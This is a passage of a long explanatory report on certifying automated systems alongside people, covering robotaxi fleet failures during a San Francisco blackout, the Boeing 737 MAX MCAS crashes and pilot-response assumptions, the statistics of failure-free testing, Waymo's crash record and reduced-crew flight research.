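The cars in that test were identical and drove in a single lane, whereas ordinary traffic is mixed. Newer systems may also behave better. Instability means only that some disturbances grow, not that all of them do. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, but moderately long simulated lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances.

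Interactions between cars can improve traffic too. In an earlier experiment on a circular track, Raphael Stern and colleagues used a single automated car to smooth out the stop-and-go waves that the human drivers around it had created.

### Why separate approval misses these effects

An authority that approves cars one at a time learns how often a single car needs help. If the cars in the invented fleet needed help at unrelated times, the assistants would receive about eight requests a minute and rarely more than 20. At the start of the blackout, they receive about 67 a minute. Data from ordinary days won't show this surge, however many miles the cars drive, because it happens only when the same event affects many cars at once.

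Robotaxi fleets have faced several such shared triggers since the blackout. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how several cars caused jams on 18 November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets.

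Waymo seems to have managed the flood better than the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) notes that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am. Storms can be forecast, but Koopman was worried about an earthquake, which would give no warning and could damage roads and communications as well as traffic lights.

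Software can make many cars fail together even without an outside event. If a company sends every car the same faulty update, they may all fail in the same way on the same day, whereas human drivers would not all pick up the same bad habit overnight.

An approval can also become outdated as use of a product grows, even if the product itself doesn't change. A company may expand its fleet from 100 cars to 1,000 using the same car, and adaptive cruise control that is harmless in one car can cause trouble once most cars on a road have it. San Francisco's agencies therefore asked the commission to match its emergency planning requirements to the size of a company's fleet, and to make companies update their plans as they expand.

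Testing a single unit also removes the feedback that makes some of these problems grow. On a test track, the tester decides what the car in front does, but in the blackout, stopped robotaxis held up other robotaxis. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline, so emergency crews had trouble reaching the people who could get the cars moved. Crash statistics might not reveal the problem either, because a stopped car can block an ambulance without a crash.

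Conflicts between two sources of authority are also easy to overlook because each source can seem safe when reviewed alone. An examiner could review TCAS and the controllers' procedures separately and correctly conclude that each keeps aircraft apart if crews obey it. To discover the danger, someone had to ask what a crew should do when the two disagreed.

Waymo's system handles such conflicts by letting the car reject an assistant's advice. This protects passengers from a mistaken assistant, but as Smith noted, a car that rejects every suggestion may stay where it is.

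All of these effects were predictable. The fleet calculation takes a few minutes, Gunter and colleagues needed only eight cars for their test, and the Japanese near-collision happened 17 months before Überlingen. But all of this evidence concerns several parts at once, and an authority that approves one car or one TCAS unit at a time has little reason to look for it.

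## How do wrong assumptions about people enter certification?

An authority can assess an airliner and its crew together and still misjudge the aircraft's safety by expecting too much of the pilots. Before certification, the manufacturer estimates what the crew will do when something fails, and this estimate helps determine how much protection the design needs. Boeing's estimate for the 737 MAX was badly wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

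### How a safety assessment works

Section 25.1309 of the American rules for large airliners requires manufacturers to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. Engineers list the ways a function can go wrong, called failure conditions, such as not working when it should or acting when it shouldn't. They grade each condition by the harm it could do, and each grade has a maximum acceptable rate.

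| Grade | Typical effect | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or clearly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew so overloaded that it may make serious mistakes, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

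The grade also affects the design. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. One sensor is then good enough for a function whose failure is major, but for one whose failure is catastrophic it fails 10,000 times too often. The manufacturer could add a second sensor and have the computer shut the function off when the two disagree. Both sensors would then have to give the same false reading in the same hour:

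1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

This is well within the limit, provided that the sensors fail independently.

### Where the crew enters the calculation

The harm a failure does often depends on how the pilots respond. An airliner that loses an engine on take-off can fly on safely only if they keep it straight. Manufacturers may therefore grade a failure by what happens after the pilots have dealt with it, which is known as taking credit for the crew's response. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from September 2019, explains that FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume the crew will respond appropriately if, among other conditions, the controls and warnings minimise crew errors.

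This credit can hide a very demanding assumption. As before, *m* is the share of failures that the crew does not handle. A major failure may occur once in 100,000 flight hours. If it destroys the aircraft whenever the crew doesn't handle it, then keeping crashes down to one in a billion hours requires:

*m* ≤ (1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 1/10,000

Crews would have to succeed 9,999 times out of 10,000. If they fail once in 100 times instead, crashes will be 100 times as frequent as the rules allow. The lower grade also removes the requirement for a backup that could have protected the aircraft when the crew failed.

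### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the 737 NG.

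MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one, so a single false reading could activate it. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with thumb switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor, and they then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

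A pilot whose aircraft starts to dive will usually pull back on the control column. In the 737, this stops the motor that moves the stabiliser if the autopilot is pushing the nose down. It did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had designed to work while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues modelled this as a state machine and found that pilots could not predict whether pulling back would help, since they might not know which system was moving the stabiliser. Rushby's method is designed to find conflicts of this kind, and a similar analysis could have exposed this one before the aircraft entered service.

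Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, found that Boeing asked the FAA hours after that approval for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

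### Four seconds to respond

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. It also expected them to then keep the aircraft level and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes using the cutout switches.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed timing. The review was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react, and that manufacturers seemed to use these four seconds as a forecast of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

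4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome this. A crew that took ten seconds to respond would face about two and a half times as much. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about this test, and it didn't. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he had not known about the test when he approved the 2016 redesign.

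The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four seconds. A NASA study of airline pilots measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight isn't expecting a failure. The three-second figure also dates from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and research on complacency suggests that pilots with more reliable automation will be slower. Manufacturers could assume a recognition time of one second without justifying it, because only shorter times required justification.

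In a less common part of the MAX's range of speeds and manoeuvres, Boeing graded the same failure as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. But its assessment also took credit for how seldom the aircraft would be there, which it put at 1 in 1,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

MCAS could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the hazardous limit, a higher failure rate than the limit for a major failure allows. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

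### Tests without the alarms

Boeing checked the grade in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, as fast and for as long as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but everything else in the cockpit was normal.

In both accidents, the false sensor reading that set off MCAS also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also set off alerts that the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment covered how MCAS and these warnings together would affect the pilots' response.

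A broader analysis of failures had a similar gap. Boeing had studied the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other, and judged it catastrophic. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it therefore did not study the more likely case of a false reading from one sensor alone, and did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

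The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the 2016 redesign of MCAS in a simulator and that the grade stayed the same. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after the version that preceded the redesign. Both accounts can be true, since a simulator session need not lead to a new written analysis. But another session without the alarms probably would not have changed the grade.

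### Three flights with a false reading

The failure occurred on three known flights, two of them by the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days.

| Flight | Left sensor's reading compared with the right | Crew's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20 degrees higher | Used the thumb switches, then the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20 degrees higher | Countered more than 20 activations with the thumb switches, but the last few only partly | 189 people died |
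| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59 degrees higher | Used the cutout switches while the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down | 157 people died |

On the first flight, a third pilot in the jump seat worked out what was happening and told the crew what to do.

Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the next crew's flight. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and kept going. He called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist. The crew then raised the flaps, a normal step after take-off that also allowed MCAS to activate. The captain corrected 21 activations without mentioning them. When he handed over control, the first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

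The Ethiopian crew should have known about MCAS, since the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They did use the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, but had to keep pulling hard to stay level because the stabiliser was still far out of position. The hand wheel for moving the stabiliser gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further out of position. The engineering simulator that the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried at Boeing did not reproduce these forces. The flight data suggest that the crew turned the motor back on about half a minute before the crash. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

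Two of the three crews lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, and other crews may have handled a false activation without reporting it. But if crews failed only once in 10,000 times, two crashes would imply about 20,000 false activations, which is not believable for an aircraft that had been in service for less than two years.

### Design, crew, maintenance or oversight?

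The investigators agree that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, but differ on which other factors mattered most. The NTSB addressed only those assumptions and the effect of multiple alerts, and did not assign blame. It noted that the problem extended beyond Boeing. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that did not help its crew diagnose the fault. In a 2002 joint study, the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

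The Joint Authorities Technical Review emphasized the certification process more. Boeing had followed the rule for modified aircraft, which focuses on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were neither changed nor affected, although MCAS depended on them. Information about MCAS was also scattered across many documents, and the assumptions about pilots were in internal Boeing papers that the FAA did not receive.

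The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and this eventually included approving the safety documents for MCAS. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. The panel thought that extensive delegation could be safe with proper oversight, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to provide it.

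The House Transportation Committee was much harsher. It blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and an FAA too close to the company it regulated. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2015, another asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, but Boeing did not change the design.

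Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called the investigation "partisan". The investigation's judgments about motive therefore deserve some caution, but the emails and meeting notes it cites are good evidence that people inside Boeing had noticed the danger.

Maintenance contributed to the first crash. A mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor the day before, and photographs he supplied as proof of the work showed a different aircraft. The captain of the flight before the crash reported the alerts but not his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 attributed its false readings to an electrical fault, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor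 and that the report included too little about the crew's performance. These disputes about the sensors and crews don't explain why one bad sensor could put an airliner into a dive, which was a matter of design.

### What section 25.1302 can demand

Section 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, is the American cockpit design rule that deals most directly with crew error. Manufacturers must show that trained pilots can safely do their tasks with the equipment, by itself and in combination with other equipment. The equipment must give pilots the information they need, behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that are reasonably expected in service.

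Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply with the rule, and nobody assessed it. If Boeing had applied the rule to MCAS, it would have been hard to justify testing the failure without its alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had applied the rule to only part of the aircraft, although the certificate implied that they had applied it to the whole aircraft. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical to install a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which alert to deal with first.

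The rule has limits even when manufacturers apply it fully. It covers equipment for the crew's use, so a manufacturer might argue that software working in the background falls outside it. It assumes that pilots have trained with the equipment, but MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS before the first crash. It excludes recklessness and lapses of skill in manual flying. It sets no maximum rate for crew errors, so a manufacturer can comply without estimating *m*. No equivalent rule covers mechanics' errors.

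### Should trained crews have coped?

Defenders of the original design can point out that the thumb switches always overrode MCAS and that the cutout switches worked on the first flight. Pilots of earlier 737s also learned the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Both crews that crashed made mistakes, and a crew that kept fully correcting the stabiliser and then used the cutout switches would probably have landed.

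Certification has to cover the crews that airlines employ, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of those crews. The FAA requires pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience before joining a major American airline, but many other countries do not. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would already know the 737 NG, but the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had only 207 hours on any 737.

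Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because both captains and the Lion Air first officer had more than 4,000 hours each on 737s. Pilots also differ in how they react to pressure. Clint Balog, who teaches aviation human performance at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some stay focused through almost unlimited warnings, and an independent test should account for those who don't.

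A manufacturer can't design for every possible mistake, and it may reasonably rely on skills that all qualified pilots have. If a design requires more than those skills, the manufacturer has to provide the training. Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly to an MCAS fault, while trying to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In *Human Factors in Complex Systems*, a presentation from the British aviation regulator, Courteney advises designers to check whether a design relies on people doing things they are known to be unlikely to do, and to make the remedy simple when the fault is hard to predict. The remedy for an MCAS fault was simple, but pilots first had to recognise the fault amid several alarms that suggested other problems.

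### What changed after the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and limits how far it moves the stabiliser so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column. Pilots also train for the failure in a simulator. These changes make the aircraft much less dependent on a fast response from pilots.

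In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now itself review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that act without a pilot's command. The Act also directed the FAA to write rules requiring assessments of significant changes to an existing airliner to cover the whole aircraft and account for realistic pilot response times.

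Another provision barred the FAA from certifying, after December 2022, any airliner without a modern alerting system. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, and to make both changes on MAX aircraft already in service. The exemption avoided mixing alerting systems within one aircraft family, which could confuse pilots who moved between versions, but it left the older system in use.

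The FAA revised section 25.1309 in 2024. The rule now states explicitly that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, a requirement that previously appeared only in guidance. It does not set response times for pilots, and as of 2026 no general FAA standard appears to have replaced the four-second assumption.

Industry has done much of the detailed work on this problem. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, including those on response times and representative pilots. In December 2024, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* published a method for predicting crew errors and judging how serious they would be. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), published a year later, is a guide to choosing pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft.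 The guides give manufacturers a practical way to test their assumptions, but they are binding only if an authority makes them part of certification.

Even better tests can't easily show that crews will fail only once in 10,000 times, because failures that rare would seldom appear in a simulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a check that avoids this difficulty. The FAA should ask whether each major failure for which the crew's response is a key protection could be catastrophic. For MCAS, the answer would have been yes, so the aircraft would have needed a second sensor however quickly its pilots could respond.

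## Why can testing not settle whether people and automation are safe together?

A manufacturer can measure how pilots respond to failures that happen fairly often, instead of guessing. But the failures that matter most in certification are so rare that no test could last long enough to measure their rate. People make testing harder still, because they change with experience and may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

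### How much failure-free testing is enough?

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs so many failure-free trials that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

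(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When *p* is small, this works out at roughly:

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the number rises to about 475. The same rule works for hours and miles.

| What the tester wants to show | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| A crew mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures | 30,000 failures |
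| Cars injure people less often than American drivers did in 2013 (77 per 100 million miles) | About 4 million miles |
| Cars kill people less often than American drivers did in 2013 (1.09 per 100 million miles) | About 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the test, and any failure would lengthen it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114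 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

The limit is reasonable. An airliner has many systems that must meet it, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even one that just met it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

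The road figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are common enough for a few million miles to be informative, so test driving can settle some questions about safety much sooner than others.

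### Can better testing shorten the wait?

Testers normally repair the faults they find, but the program improves more slowly as testing continues. Any prediction of when it will be good enough has to account for this slowdown. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to find out is to run the program for a long time again.

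Butler and Finelli projected how six experimental programs would improve until each met the one-in-a-billion requirement. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a prediction about the next thousand, but not about the next billion. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a simple design or long service by a very similar product.

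Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers now allow far more simulated tests of pure software, but they note that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the program that checks the software's answers. They also deny having set a fixed limit for all systems. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. But he doesn't expect quantification to be practical in every case.

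Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, although nobody had demonstrated the one-in-a-billion figure before the aircraft entered service. Testing still finds faults and rules out bad designs, but it can't supply most of the confidence needed to claim a figure that low.

### What people add to the problem

A computer can run a flight program thousands of times overnight, but a pilot has to fly each test in real time. A pilot can also be properly surprised only once or twice, because after an unexpected failure in the simulator they will be waiting for another. To show that pilots mishandle fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures, a manufacturer might therefore need to test about 30,000 pilots and see no mistakes. If 20 pilots all cope, a good result for a typical experiment, pilots could still be mishandling as many as 14 per cent of failures.

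The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, so results from one site may not apply to another. The operator is part of that environment, so results from test pilots may not apply to airline crews, as Boeing found with MCAS.

Operators also change how they act in response to a new system after it goes on sale, often in ways its designers did not intend. This is called behavioural adaptation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as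 using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but a one-day test would have missed this change.

Adaptation can also make a system safer, as when operators learn where the automation is weak. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, object to treating people only as the weak link. After an earthquake and tsunami cut all power at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, operators used car batteries to get sensor readings. A test built from prepared scenarios would capture little of that kind of improvisation.

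Feary and Roth also cite a Boeing review of 75 fatal airliner accidents between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. Many accidents happen only when several ordinary circumstances coincide. In February 2009, a Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam with a faulty radio altimeter on the captain's side. The crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the autothrottle was using that altimeter's readings. The autothrottle reduced power too far, and the display showed the same words the crew would have expected in normal operation. The first officer was in the later stages of training. The aircraft stalled, and nine people died.

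Some invented figures show how quickly such combinations multiply. Suppose a cockpit has 10 relevant modes and 20 possible faults, and the tester wants to cover five levels of pilot experience and four kinds of weather:

10 × 20 × 5 × 4 = 4,000

Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 failures are mishandled in each combination would take 300 trials per combination, or 1.2 million simulator sessions. If two faults can occur together, the 190 possible pairs add 38,000 combinations. Testers can leave out impossible or harmless combinations, but they have to decide which ones are harmless. Boeing knew about the altimeter fault before the Amsterdam accident and had not considered it a safety hazard.

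### What Waymo's mileage shows

Robotaxis avoid some of these difficulties because nobody sits in the driving seat, and they have now driven far enough to be compared directly with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas. It found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer such crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

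A difference this large cannot be luck, so the remaining doubt is about the comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a study of the company's first 56.7 million miles, bases its human figures on police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report its own to the federal regulator. On an earlier version of its data page, Waymo also describes the human figures as applying to surface streets, so they would be a poor guide to its safety on freeways.

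Independent researchers have reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68 per cent fewer per mile for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure. The human drivers compared include some who were drunk or half asleep, so the study doesn't show that the cars are safer than an alert, sober driver. The advantage may also vary between cities, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports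 Austin as an exception.

There is less evidence about the most serious harms. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still a large improvement. The record can't yet settle much about deaths alone, because Waymo's 271 million miles is just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

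Crash rates also don't measure obstruction, as in the San Francisco blackout. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the head of the American road safety regulator wrote to the industry in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that Waymo's main weakness was stopping where it shouldn't. One passenger described a car that braked hard at the edge of its Miami service area and blocked a highway on-ramp.

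Waymo's record is strong evidence about its whole operation in these cities, including its cars, remote assistants and maintenance staff. If Waymo cut the number of assistants or moved to a city with snow, part of that evidence would no longer apply.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to supervised cars

Waymo distinguishes sharply between driverless cars and Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla and so has an interest in saying this, but there is a good statistical reason to keep the records of the two kinds of car separate.

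The crash rate of a supervised car depends partly on its driver. Suppose a car would crash once every 1,000 miles if nobody intervened. With a trained test driver who misses 1 in 10,000 of the errors that would cause a crash, it would crash once every 10 million miles. With owners who miss 1 in 1,000, the same car would crash ten times as often. Neither rate measures how safe the car would be with nobody watching. Waymo's figures don't fill the gap for supervised cars, because they don't measure how well owners watch.

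The direct evidence on supervised driving is much less encouraging. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models. They found little sign that adding partial automation to simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, prevented more crashes. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot both require the driver to supervise, but in a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users and 42 per cent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

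These studies don't show that partial automation causes crashes. Cars that have it usually have other safety features too, and insurance records often can't show whether it was on at the time. Manufacturers' claims that their systems are safer than human drivers have the same problem. Drivers tend to use partial automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and may switch it off when conditions become difficult. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of road and driver with the system on and off, but most manufacturers don't publish enough data to make one. The systems are also changing quickly, so results for older Nissans and BMWs may not apply to newer cars.

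### Research on flying with fewer pilots

Aviation regulators faced a similar question when manufacturers proposed taking a pilot out of the cockpit for part of a long flight. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on duty for take-off and landing, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would have one pilot for the whole flight. Nobody could test either arrangement by letting airlines try it and counting accidents.

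The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead commissioned a research project led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Its researchers reviewed earlier studies, assessed the risks and ran simulator experiments with airline pilots. They asked whether the new arrangement could be shown to match the standard of today's two-pilot operation. In a simulator, researchers can create a rare emergency and see how pilots deal with it, without waiting for one to happen. They can then combine the result with records of how often such emergencies occur. This greatly reduces the testing needed, though the answer depends on whether the researchers thought of the right emergencies.

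The project reported in 2025 that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for extended minimum-crew operations with current cockpit designs. A lone pilot has nobody to notice a wrong setting or take over at once after a sudden illness. The pilot may also become drowsy or need to leave for the toilet. The resting pilot can return, but someone who has just woken from deep sleep thinks slowly for several minutes. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms.

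The finding doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise would cause more accidents, and a better cockpit might solve some of these problems. But two-pilot crews have a long and excellent safety record, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who want to replace them. Regulators had less reason to demand the same proof from robotaxi companies, because human drivers crash much more often than airline crews do.

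### When the software changes

Software updates can make test evidence out of date before there is enough of it. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo's analysis covered more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026. The total three months later suggests that its cars now drive roughly 50 million miles a quarter. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks (a hypothetical interval), each version would drive about 25 million miles. That is plenty for measuring injuries, but less than a tenth of the mileage needed for deaths under the rule of three.

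Miles driven by an earlier version still count for something if the new version is similar. But it is hard to decide how similar the two are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure. Changing a few lines of code can introduce a serious fault. A December 2025 post in a discussion among safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but defends making the calculation anyway. If a company has too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts, it certainly has too few in reality.

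Learned components add another problem. Engineers write the rules of a conventional autopilot, so they can in principle list its modes and search them as Rushby did. A neural network, a program with millions or billions of numbers tuned to fit examples, has no such list. The software around it may have named modes, but within one mode the network may respond differently to two street scenes that look the same to a person. The operator then has no rule to learn, and a tester can't tell when the tests have covered everything.

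*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests that designers ask whether such a component gives the same answer when it receives the same input twice, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer, and how badly it performs just outside the conditions it was designed for. The paper applies these questions to an imaginary airport where AI recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If the recommended order keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore it or accept it without understanding it, and tests of the program's accuracy would not reveal either reaction.

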